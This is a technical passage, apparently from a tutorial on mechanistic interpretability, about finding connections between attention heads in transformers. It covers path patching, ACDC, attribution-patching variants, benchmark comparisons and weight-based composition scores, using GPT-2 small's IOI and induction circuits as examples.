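The starting value, with nothing removed from the circuit, is uncertain. The same experiment lists it as 2.62, but the overall result that Wang and colleagues report for the circuit works out to 3.10. Differences of a few tenths therefore mean little, but removing the S-inhibition heads clearly destroys most of the behaviour. Removing the name movers seems to do much less harm because backup name mover heads take over. Each number measures the effect of everything a group of heads does inside the circuit, not the strength of an individual arrow.

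The backward search ended with the previous-token and duplicate-token heads. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are in the first layer, so no earlier heads could influence them. Heads 2.2, 3.0 and 4.11 do have earlier heads, but the diagram shows no arrows into them. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check from the weights whether the duplicate-token heads compare tokens.

Variengien, one of the paper's authors, made these limits explicit when he tested the circuit more strictly. He had to let every route from the embeddings reach the inputs that the circuit does not explain. These included the queries of the S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads, the keys and values of the duplicate-token heads, and the values of the previous-token heads. The lack of arrows at these inputs in the diagram means that nobody had traced them fully, or that no single head stood out there.

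### Testing a whole set of paths

Each search above tests one link and lets everything after it recompute. For example, patching the route from an induction head into the S-inhibition heads' values shows that the answer depends on this link, but not that the effect then travels through the name movers' queries. The effect could reach the logits by any route from the S-inhibition heads. Each arrow in the diagram may therefore be real even if the arrows don't form the chain that the diagram suggests.

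Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to test such a claim. They define a hypothesis as a list of important paths, each running from the input to the output. They feed the original prompt into the important paths and a counterfactual prompt into every other path. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. In the IOI search, by contrast, a large change indicated a real connection.

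The difficulty is that one component can lie on both important and unimportant paths. Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. One path goes through both layers, two go through one layer each, and one skips both. Now suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ writes. Only the path through both layers should then receive the counterfactual prompt x′:

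output = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Here the layer f₀ runs on both prompts, and f₁ receives the result from one while the output receives the result from the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply the same expansion to any model that can be written as a graph without loops. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but many paths share the same calculations, so the software can store and reuse results. They use a single counterfactual prompt for all the unimportant paths, partly to save computation. Also, three heads that do the same job would otherwise carry information from three different prompts, and their average might be unlike anything the model normally produces.

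To score a hypothesis, they compare two average changes:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with the unimportant paths patched) / (change with every path patched)

They take the size of the change on each example before averaging, so an increase on one example cannot hide a decrease on another.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main test case was the induction head, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The model has one previous-token head, 0.0, and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. They first treated only the textbook routes as important. These run from the current token to the query, from the token to be copied to the value, and from the previous-token head to the key. They ran the model on ordinary web text and measured the effect on its loss (how badly it predicts the next token). The textbook account explained 28.2%, on a scale where ignoring the induction heads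 altogether scores 0%.

They then added paths to the hypothesis and measured the score again. Several first-layer heads partly attend to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token there, and the induction heads also use these copies. Including them raised the score for the value input alone from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the query input from 48.7% to 72.6%. A comparable change to the keys helped little. Letting the keys and queries draw on the last three tokens also improved the score, which suggests that the model matches short phrases as well as single words. With all these additions, the hypothesis scored 55.2%.

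Much of the remainder came from head 1.5. Besides induction, this head raises the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, such as "Newport" in an article about festivals there, whatever the current token is. Once Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the paths for this, the score reached 73.5%. The arrow from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys was correct, but a diagram with only that arrow would have left out most of what the induction heads do on real text.

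A hypothesis can get a high score while omitting components that the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that vote on an answer. Any majority is enough to fix the outcome, so a hypothesis that lists only a bare majority gets a perfect score even though the model uses them all. They also tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where the model should continue with a suitable number. With the MLPs left intact, treating 8 of the 144 heads as important recovered 98.0% of the effect. Those 8 are therefore enough on these prompts, but the other 136 may also contribute.

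### Keys and queries traced separately in another model

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, used path patching on a small model in which one head's key and query come from clearly different earlier computations. Two layers process the prompt (the encoder) and two write the answer (the decoder), and each layer has eight attention heads of each type it uses. The model learns to apply rules from examples. A prompt might contain the question "B S A", the definitions "A = red" and "B = blue", and the example "A S B = blue red". The right answer is "red blue", because S swaps the order. The model solved 98% of test problems that combined definitions in ways it had not seen in training.

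One decoder head is mainly responsible for writing the answer. It takes its queries from the answer so far and its keys and values from the prompt, and it attends to the colour that the model is about to output. Tang and colleagues froze this head's queries, looked for the heads that supply its keys, and found two that act in sequence. Encoder head 0.5 gives each symbol its position in the question, so A receives "third". Encoder head 1.1 then copies this position from A to "red", so the key at "red" contains "third".

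The query comes from elsewhere. Decoder head 0.6 steps through the output side of the example, and for the first word of the answer it attends to "blue". There it picks up the position of the matching symbol: in "A S B", B comes third. Two encoder heads, 1.0 and 1.2, put this information there. The query therefore contains "third" as well, matches the key at "red", and the model outputs "red". As a diagram:

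encoder 0.5 → value of encoder 1.1 → key of the output head

encoder 1.0 and 1.2 → value of decoder 0.6 → query of the output head

Every arrow before the last enters a head through its value input, because the heads in the middle pass on what they receive. If the arrows only showed which heads were connected, and not which input each arrow entered, a reader could not see that the two chains meet in a comparison.

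Tang and colleagues replaced a sender's output with its average rather than its output from a counterfactual prompt, so they needed three passes instead of four. They also tested complete chains, which the IOI searches did not do. They recorded the effect of one head on the next, inserted that into the following head, and continued to the end, with averages in place of all other inputs.

They also ablated heads in two opposite ways. For the output head's keys, they removed every encoder head's contribution except one and checked whether the output head still attended to the right colour. This finds heads that are sufficient on their own. It failed for the chain into the query because heads 1.0 and 1.2 carry complementary information. One passes on the symbol's position and the other the function sign's, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the model compares them to work out which place the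 symbol occupies. They found these two heads by removing one head at a time, which identifies necessary heads but can miss a head whose information also arrives by another route.

The study's best evidence comes from testing a prediction. If the output head matches positions, swapping the positions of A and B at the start of the key chain should make it attend to "blue" instead of "red", even with its query frozen. The swap had this effect, but it did not fully control the words the model produced, because other heads do similar work. Most of the study's path-patching scores measure the output head's attention, not the final answer, so they are better evidence of how that head chooses a token than of how much the model depends on it.

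### Larger models and shared keys

Oh and Demberg (2026) applied the backward search to much larger models, from the Gemma and Llama families, in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*. They gave the models descriptions of boxes and their contents, told them to swap the contents of two boxes, and asked what one of the two now held. They worked back from the answer in five stages and labelled each arrow V or Q to show whether they had patched the receiver's values or its queries. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the circuit left after pruning had 38 of the 672 heads and gave the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

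Oh and Demberg's search has two limitations. It kept a fixed number of heads at each stage (50, 50, 25, 10 and 10), so every stage returned candidates whether or not they mattered. Pruning later removed the entire last group from the Gemma circuit. The search also left out keys. In a separate experiment, Oh and Demberg shifted the queries or keys of one group of heads to point to a different box and measured how far the heads' attention moved. In the Gemma model, shifting the queries had the larger effect (2.66, against 2.08 for the keys). In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, shifting the keys had an effect of 1.20, while shifting the queries had an effect of 0.18, about the same as a random shift. A diagram of the Llama model with only V and Q arrows therefore leaves out the input that matters most to where these heads attend.

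Each head in GPT-2 small has its own keys and values, but in many newer models several heads share them, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Replacing a shared key changes what every head in the group attends to, so the effect cannot be attributed to a single arrow. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) addresses this in a model where four heads share each set of keys by recomputing one head's attention scores with the replacement keys and leaving the keys that the other three read unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by patching each head's output just before it goes through W_O. This separates the heads but cannot show whether an earlier head acted through the query, the key or the value.

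## Estimating all connections at once

Wang and colleagues needed only about 700 tests for the IOI diagram because they tested receivers in groups. Testing each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small separately would take at least one patched run per edge for every pair of prompts, or about 6.5 million runs for 200 pairs. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists 179,749 edges for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters. Automatic methods reduce the number of runs either by skipping tests or by estimating their results from gradients.

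### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search backwards from the output. "Removing" an edge means replacing what it carries with its value from the counterfactual prompt.

1. Start with the full graph, and run the model on the counterfactual prompts to store the replacement values.
2. Go to the last node, the logits, and take the edges that enter it one at a time, from the latest sender to the earliest.
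3. Remove the edge, run the model, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the new one.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Move to the next node back and repeat, until no nodes remain.

A head with no outgoing edges left cannot affect the output, so ACDC can skip the edges into it. This avoids many tests, but the search is still slow. When Khadka ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, it took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour, with 11,918 for IOI.

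ACDC tests each edge with all the edges it rejected earlier already removed. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because doing so changes little, and then has to keep the other. The circuit can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where it did.

ACDC's best result was on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these covered all five component types in the published circuit. On IOI, one ACDC circuit contained only heads from the published circuit and enough of the chain to solve the task. But ACDC found the negative name movers only when τ was very small, even with KL divergence as the measure.

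### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with a single calculation. Let u(x) and u(x′) be a sender's output on the original and counterfactual prompts, v the receiver's input, and L the logit difference. Patching the edge changes v by u(x′) − u(x). If L responded to that change in a straight line, the effect would be

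effect ≈ (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂L/∂v

The gradient ∂L/∂v gives how steeply L rises or falls with each of the 768 numbers in v during the original run. Because v is the sum of the senders' contributions, L has the same gradient with respect to each contribution, so one gradient can be used for every edge into that input. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs, so one output change per sender and one gradient per receiver input are enough to score all 32,491 edges. For example, the score for the edge from head 7.3 to the query of head 9.9 is the dot product of the change in 7.3's output and the gradient at 9.9's query input.

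The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward passes to get the outputs and one backward pass to get the gradients. Zhang and Wang timed it at 1.6 seconds for all of GPT-2 small's edges on 100 examples, on one GPU. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps as many of the top ones as desired.

KL divergence cannot be used as L here. It has its minimum value of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used the logit difference for IOI instead.

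Syed and colleagues tested how well EAP and ACDC each separated the published circuit's edges from the rest on three tasks. EAP did better on two. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive scores. Scores for edges from the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads were centred on zero.

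But the individual estimates were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The worst overestimates involved edges from the embedding. It is odd that such inaccurate estimates found circuits better than actual patching did. Part of the explanation may be that the methods were judged against published circuits found by people, which probably contain unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive, which improved the results on the Python task.

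### Where a straight line fails

A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose it attends to two tokens, with scores of 8 and 0. The weight on the first token is

P = e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁰) = 0.99966

and the slope of P with respect to the first score is

P(1 − P) = 0.000335

Suppose the counterfactual prompt lowers the first score from 8 to 0. The linear estimate of the change in attention is −8 × 0.000335 = −0.0027. But the two scores are now equal, so the attention weight actually falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4997. The estimate is about 186 times too small, and an edge responsible for the whole change in score would look irrelevant.

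This error affects edges into queries and keys. A head's output is linear in its values, so the receiving head's softmax cannot distort the estimate for an edge into its values, though later heads still can. A diagram drawn from gradients may therefore show too few arrows into queries and keys compared with arrows into values, especially for heads that attend sharply to one token, as the name movers do.

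### Averaging gradients between the two runs

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* examines a variant called EAP-IG, after "integrated gradients", which takes gradients at several points on a line between the original run and the counterfactual run. If g(t) is the gradient at the receiver's input a fraction t of the way along the line, then with m steps

effect ≈ (u(x′) − u(x)) · [g(0) + g(1/m) + ... + g((m − 1)/m)] / m

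With one step, this is ordinary EAP. In the softmax example, five steps use the slopes at scores of 8, 6.4, 4.8, 3.2 and 1.6 and give an estimate of −0.30. This is still too small in magnitude, but large enough to keep the edge from being dismissed.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five steps, which require five forward and five backward passes over the data. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the task about years, while every setting above two gave similar, high faithfulness. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps for an accurate average. According to the paper, five are enough because accuracy matters little for this purpose. EAP-IG finds circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, even though its scores do not closely match the effects of true patching.

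That is acceptable if one only wants a set of edges, but using the scores to set the thickness of the arrows will mislead the reader. Zhang and Wang point out another reason for caution: EAP-IG moves all the senders towards their counterfactual values together. An edge's score therefore also reflects changes elsewhere in the model, which the result of an exact patch does not.

### A second-order correction, and head 4.11

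Zhang and Wang add a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If δ is the change in the patched value and H the matrix of second derivatives of L,

effect ≈ ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing the whole of H. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and apply the correction at each. The softmax example shows what each version can do:

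| Method | Estimated change in attention |
|---|---|
| gradient at the original run | −0.003 |
| gradient plus one second-order correction | −0.013 |
| average of five gradients | −0.300 |
| five steps, each with a second-order correction | −0.476 |
| exact | −0.500 |

A single correction hardly helps here, because the curve's slope and curvature are both small at the starting point. The size of the correction is still a useful warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, which is 4.0 in this example and should be well below 1 if the estimate is sound.

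Their tests were mainly on whole heads, to which the same formula applies. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error for the five most important heads fell from 18.1% of the range of true effects to 12.0% with one correction and 3.0% with five steps. On IOI in Pythia-410M, another small model, one correction increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps reduced it to 18.0%. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, the error was still 40.7% after five steps, so exact patching is still needed.

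The clearest case is head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. Exact patching on 50 IOI prompts measured its effect as 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit made of the 26 highest-ranked heads (the size of the published one) would have left it out. One second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use as a warning level.

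Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, which appears to be a mistake. Wang and colleagues found in their tests that it is a previous-token head, and such a head would produce the diagonal attention pattern that Zhang and Wang describe. Zhang and Wang also label 9.9 a negative name mover and 10.7 a name mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

The wrong label affects the explanation but not the measured ranks. Zhang and Wang attribute the error to an interaction between duplicate detection and the swapped names. There may be a simpler explanation, though nobody has tested it here. As a previous-token head, 4.11 acts through the induction heads' keys, so its influence has to pass through a softmax, and then through another when the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

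Computing the correction for all heads together keeps the running time low, at about 2.8 times that of attribution patching in GPT-2 small. But in Zhang and Wang's description, each head's correction is its share of a single product computed for the whole model, so it also includes interactions with changes in other heads. Correcting each head or edge in isolation would avoid this but lose much of the time saved.

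### Keeping token positions apart

EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. The scores cancel if patching the edge helps at one position and hurts at another. Summing can also rank an edge with a small effect at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

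Their method scores each edge separately at each position, and it adds edges that run between positions inside a head. For a head that moves information from token k to token q, there are three such edges:

- The value edge replaces the value at k.
- The key edge replaces the key at k.
- The query edge replaces the query at q, but only in the score between q and k.

For each edge, Haklay and colleagues recompute the head's softmax and output exactly, then multiply the change in output by the gradient there:

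effect ≈ (new head output − original head output) · ∂L/∂(head output)

With scores of 8 and 0, this gives the correct change of −0.4997 in the attention weight, and only the later parts of the model remain approximate. The exact step applies to replacing a whole key or query, regardless of which earlier heads contributed to it. It identifies the pair of tokens that matters, but the arrow from a particular earlier head into that key still depends on the ordinary gradient.

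On the task about years, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. This is partly because an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. For texts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

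### A learned search, and results on a common benchmark

Khadka's MechRL (2026) is designed to avoid a new search for every behaviour. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or all the edges leaving one component, and runs the model after each cut. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours and then applied it to seven new ones without further training. It reached faithfulness of at least 0.826 on five of them: simple syllogisms, opposite syllogisms, country capitals, multiple-choice answers and gendered pronouns.

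The agent is a poor choice for finding one circuit. On IOI it used 2,528 forward passes, after training that had already taken about 600,000, and kept 1,123 edges. ACDC kept 211, at somewhat lower faithfulness. The agent's circuits are more useful as evidence about EAP-IG. A circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score would have left out between 30% and 50% of the edges the agent kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. EAP-IG had therefore ranked some necessary edges too low.

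The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, makes it possible to compare methods on the same models and tasks. It builds circuits of increasing size from each method's scores and reports two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve of performance recovered, where higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' performance lies from the full model's, where lower is better. Zhang and Wang ran four methods through the official evaluator, computing the second-order scores for each edge in isolation. These are their results for IOI:

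| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Gemma-2-2B, CPR | Gemma-2-2B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.19 | 0.0352 | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| EAP-IG | 1.83 | 0.0321 | 3.29 | 0.0541 |
| one second-order correction | 2.11 | 0.0245 | 1.35 | 0.0509 |
| five second-order steps | 2.24 | 0.0253 | 2.15 | 0.0544 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out components such as the negative name movers. CMD is the better measure for a diagram meant to show what the model does. The five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang completed. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where plain EAP had the best CMD. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all six combinations, but a worse CMD in all three that used Gemma. The comparison omits newer scoring rules such as RelP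 and GIM, so it does not show which method currently leads the benchmark.

### When to measure an edge again

Every estimated edge that will appear in the final diagram should get an exact test. This needs little compute, since checking 50 edges with the four passes of path patching takes at most 200 passes per pair of prompts. The test has to match the definition of the edge. EAP treats routes through MLPs as separate edges, so checking one of its scores by path patching requires holding fixed both the heads and the MLPs between sender and receiver.

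Low-scoring edges are harder to check because there are too many to test them all. The best ones to test are just below the cutoff. In Zhang and Wang's IOI test, the second-order correction hardly changed the overall ranking of heads, but it raised the overlap with the true top 20 from 95% to 100%. Whatever their score, edges are also worth testing if they feed into the query or key of a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, or if their scores have opposite signs at different positions.

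The reliability score can narrow the choice further. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is more useful for choosing which components to test than which to discard. The score is undefined when an estimate is exactly zero, and Zhang and Wang flag such components automatically.

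## Reading connections from the weights

Patching and gradients measure connections on particular prompts, so they miss connections that matter only on other text. The product W_QK(2) W_OV(1), from the expansion of the attention score, does not depend on the prompt. If it is large by a suitable measure, the later head can read much of what the earlier head can write. Computing this size for each connection gives a map of what GPT-2 small's heads could pass to one another, without running the model.

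### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure the size of the product with the Frobenius norm, written ‖ ‖ here, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They divide by the norms of the two matrices, so that heads with large weights do not automatically score higher. With the earlier head marked (1) and the later head (2), the three scores are

Q-composition = ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

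K-composition = ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

V-composition = ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

The first line needs a transpose because the query side is on the left of W_QK in x_qᵀ W_QK x_k. All three scores lie between 0 and 1.

To interpret a score, it helps to split the matrices into simpler pieces. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of components:

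W = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

The v_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u_i. The singular values s_i are positive. Component i measures how much of the input lies along v_i, multiplies that by s_i, and writes the result along u_i. Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so its QK and OV matrices have 64 components each.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that the squared score is a weighted average over pairs of components. (This is not the Wang of the IOI paper.)

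score² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here q_l is component l's share of the earlier head's squared singular values, p_k is component k's share of the later head's, and θ_kl is the angle between the direction l writes and the direction k reads.

This formula gives the score to expect by chance. Suppose the two heads' directions are unrelated, so that they point at random in a stream of d dimensions. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The shares p and q each sum to 1, so the weighted average is also 1/d, whatever the singular values. A typical score for unrelated heads is therefore about

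1/√d = 1/√768 = 0.036

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average score of random matrices would be 0.016, so raw scores from models of different widths are not comparable. Elhage and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

### How a real connection can score below chance

Suppose each head has 64 equal singular values. One direction that the earlier head writes is also a direction that the later head reads, and all the others are perpendicular. Every share is then 1/64, and only one of the 4,096 pairs of directions has a nonzero cosine:

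score² = 1/64 × 1/64 × 1, so score = 1/64 = 0.016

That is less than half the chance level, although the shared direction may carry all the information the later head uses. Randomly oriented heads score higher because all their directions overlap a little. The squared cosines between them add up to about 4,096/768 = 5.3, compared with 1 here.

Now take only the component of the earlier head that writes the shared direction, and score it against the whole of the later head. Its share q is 1, so

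score² = 1 × 1/64, so score = 1/8 = 0.125

This is about three and a half times the chance level, and the other 63 components of the earlier head score zero.

Wang's communication map covers the heads and MLP neurons of seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, and takes 15 seconds to compute for GPT-2 small. Wang expresses each squared score as a number of standard deviations above or below chance, and finds that 70–89% of head pairs are far from chance. Some pairs are strongly coupled, and Wang describes those far below chance as avoiding each other. That description would also apply to the two heads in the example, even though there is a working channel between them.

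Wang finds the known induction circuits among the strongest couplings. One group of closely coupled heads in GPT-2 small includes all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating the group removes 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. This is limited evidence for the individual edges, because removing all the induction heads should stop most copying however the heads are connected. A more specific test used the pooled scores to find two dimensions of the residual stream that many heads share. Deleting them removed 82–96% of induction in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

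### The corrected figure of 2021

Elhage and colleagues plotted composition scores for the two-layer model in which they studied induction heads. The figure showed only K-composition between a single first-layer head and the induction heads. They concluded that most heads in the model were not involved in any substantial composition.

After publication, they discovered a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The products AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the library could compute these faster by reordering the factors, which can turn a 768 × 768 product into a 64 × 64 one. It also did this for the Frobenius norm, which can change with the order. For example, suppose A keeps the first of two coordinates and sets the second to zero, while B moves the second coordinate into first place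 and sets the second to zero. AB applies B first, and A then keeps the coordinate that B moved, so AB has a norm of 1. BA applies A first, which removes the only coordinate B would keep, so BA has a norm of 0.

For K-composition, the intended quantity was

‖W_Q(2)ᵀ W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1)‖

and the library computed this or a similar reordering:

‖W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1) W_Q(2)ᵀ‖

The faulty version puts W_V(1) next to W_Q(2)ᵀ, so it also depends on whether the earlier head takes its content from the same directions the later head uses for its query. In an induction circuit, the directions match because both heads use the identity of token A. The faulty score was therefore large for the induction connection and filtered out other kinds of composition.

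In the corrected figure, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition around it. Mainly, two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This weakens the claim that most heads do not compose, but it does not affect the finding that virtual attention heads matter little in this model, because that came from a separate ablation experiment.

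The wrong figure was easy to believe because it agreed with a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had confirmed in other ways. Multiplying out a few of the full matrices and comparing the norms would have exposed the bug. This is a sensible check on any fast implementation.

### Scoring single components

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has known connections on which to test the scores. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads known to be connected did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used SVD to split one head of each pair into its 64 components and scored each one separately. They write 8.6.2 for component 2 of head 8.6, numbering components from zero in order of decreasing singular value.

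The connections now stood out. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6 when paired with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. The other three S-inhibition heads each had a dominant component too. In duplicate-token head 3.0, components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 scored far higher than the rest when paired with the S-inhibition heads' value inputs.

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured the inhibition score, which is 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Removing the highest-scoring component of an S-inhibition head lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit removed one of 64 components from one of four heads with similar functions. For the two heads in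 layer 8, the result is also good evidence of a direct connection, as path patching defines it. Heads in layer 9 read the stream before any of them has written to it, so the only possible indirect route to 9.9 is through the MLP of layer 8.

Merullo and colleagues got a better idea of how much these components contribute from the opposite experiment, in which they kept only one component of each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components picked out by the composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. Head 9.9 therefore doesn't use what the S-inhibition heads write most strongly on this task. This helps explain why scores for whole heads perform so badly, since they give the largest singular values the most weight.

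Each component writes along a single line, so researchers can also control it directly. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of 8.10 with multiples of the direction that 8.10.1 writes. Moving one way along the line made 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position.

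The same channel is active outside the IOI task. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a shopping list, repeated all but one of the items in a different order, and had the model name the missing one. They then set three S-inhibition components to values chosen according to the position of the right answer. This raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. The channel can therefore direct the model to an item on a list, but choosing the values required knowing the answer's position, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has a better way of solving the task.

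### Narrow and broad channels

Merullo and colleagues examined key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Path patching supports this connection, but they found no dominant component among those of 4.11.

A likely reason is that the connections carry different amounts of information. An S-inhibition head has to indicate one of two positions, for which a single direction is enough, whereas a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. A score for whole matrices should do better with a connection that uses many directions, and the induction circuit is the one that Elhage and colleagues and Wang found with such scores.

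*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the 64-dimensional space a head can write to with the 64-dimensional space a later head's query, key or value matrix can read from, ignoring singular values. Its measure, the projection kernel, is the sum of the squared cosines of the 64 angles between the two spaces. It equals n if the spaces share exactly n dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular.

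In a two-layer model like the one from 2021, the top induction head should be connected to two previous-token heads. The projection kernel was large for these two pairs and small for all others. The composition score picked out only one of the two and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank head pairs similarly overall, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones a researcher would draw, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

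Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that a standard procedure for simplifying the weights changes composition scores substantially, even though it leaves the model's predictions the same. Two people could therefore compute different scores for the same model, so anyone who draws a diagram from these scores should state how they prepared the weights.

The projection kernel does not solve the problem of narrow channels. In the worked example it would equal 1, compared with 5.3 for random heads. It and the component scores succeed on different parts of the IOI circuit:

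| Connection found by path patching | Component scores (Merullo and colleagues) | Projection kernel (Yamagiwa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name movers' queries | a dominant component in all four heads | 8.10 → 9.6 is among the 20 strongest |
| duplicate-token head 3.0 → S-inhibition heads' values | two dominant components | not among the 20 strongest |
| previous-token head 4.11 → induction heads' keys | no dominant component | among the 20 strongest |

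The IOI circuit is a slightly unfair test of either method, because the model uses the same weights for everything it does. A high score between two heads with no role in IOI may be noise, or it may be a connection that the model uses for some other behaviour.

There is less evidence from other models. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find one S-inhibition head in Pythia-160M, and a single component again dominated its connection to a name mover. Yamagiwa and colleagues independently confirmed that whole-matrix scores are noisy in GPT-2 small. They also found that the projection kernel recovered IOI connections more clearly in that model, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. They did not use single components, so their work does not replicate Merullo and colleagues' main result.

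Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before the dot product. A head then has no single QK matrix, and Merullo and colleagues note that Q- and K-composition scores cannot be calculated cleanly. The projection kernel avoids this problem by using the query or key matrix alone. The rotation comes after that matrix, so it does not change which directions of the residual stream the head can read.

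### Why a connection in the weights may go unused

In Merullo and colleagues' search, the component with the highest score for 9.9's query was 8.3.0, which is not from an S-inhibition head. Removing it changed the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. Someone drawing the IOI circuit from the scores alone would therefore draw the thickest arrow from a head that hardly matters on those prompts.

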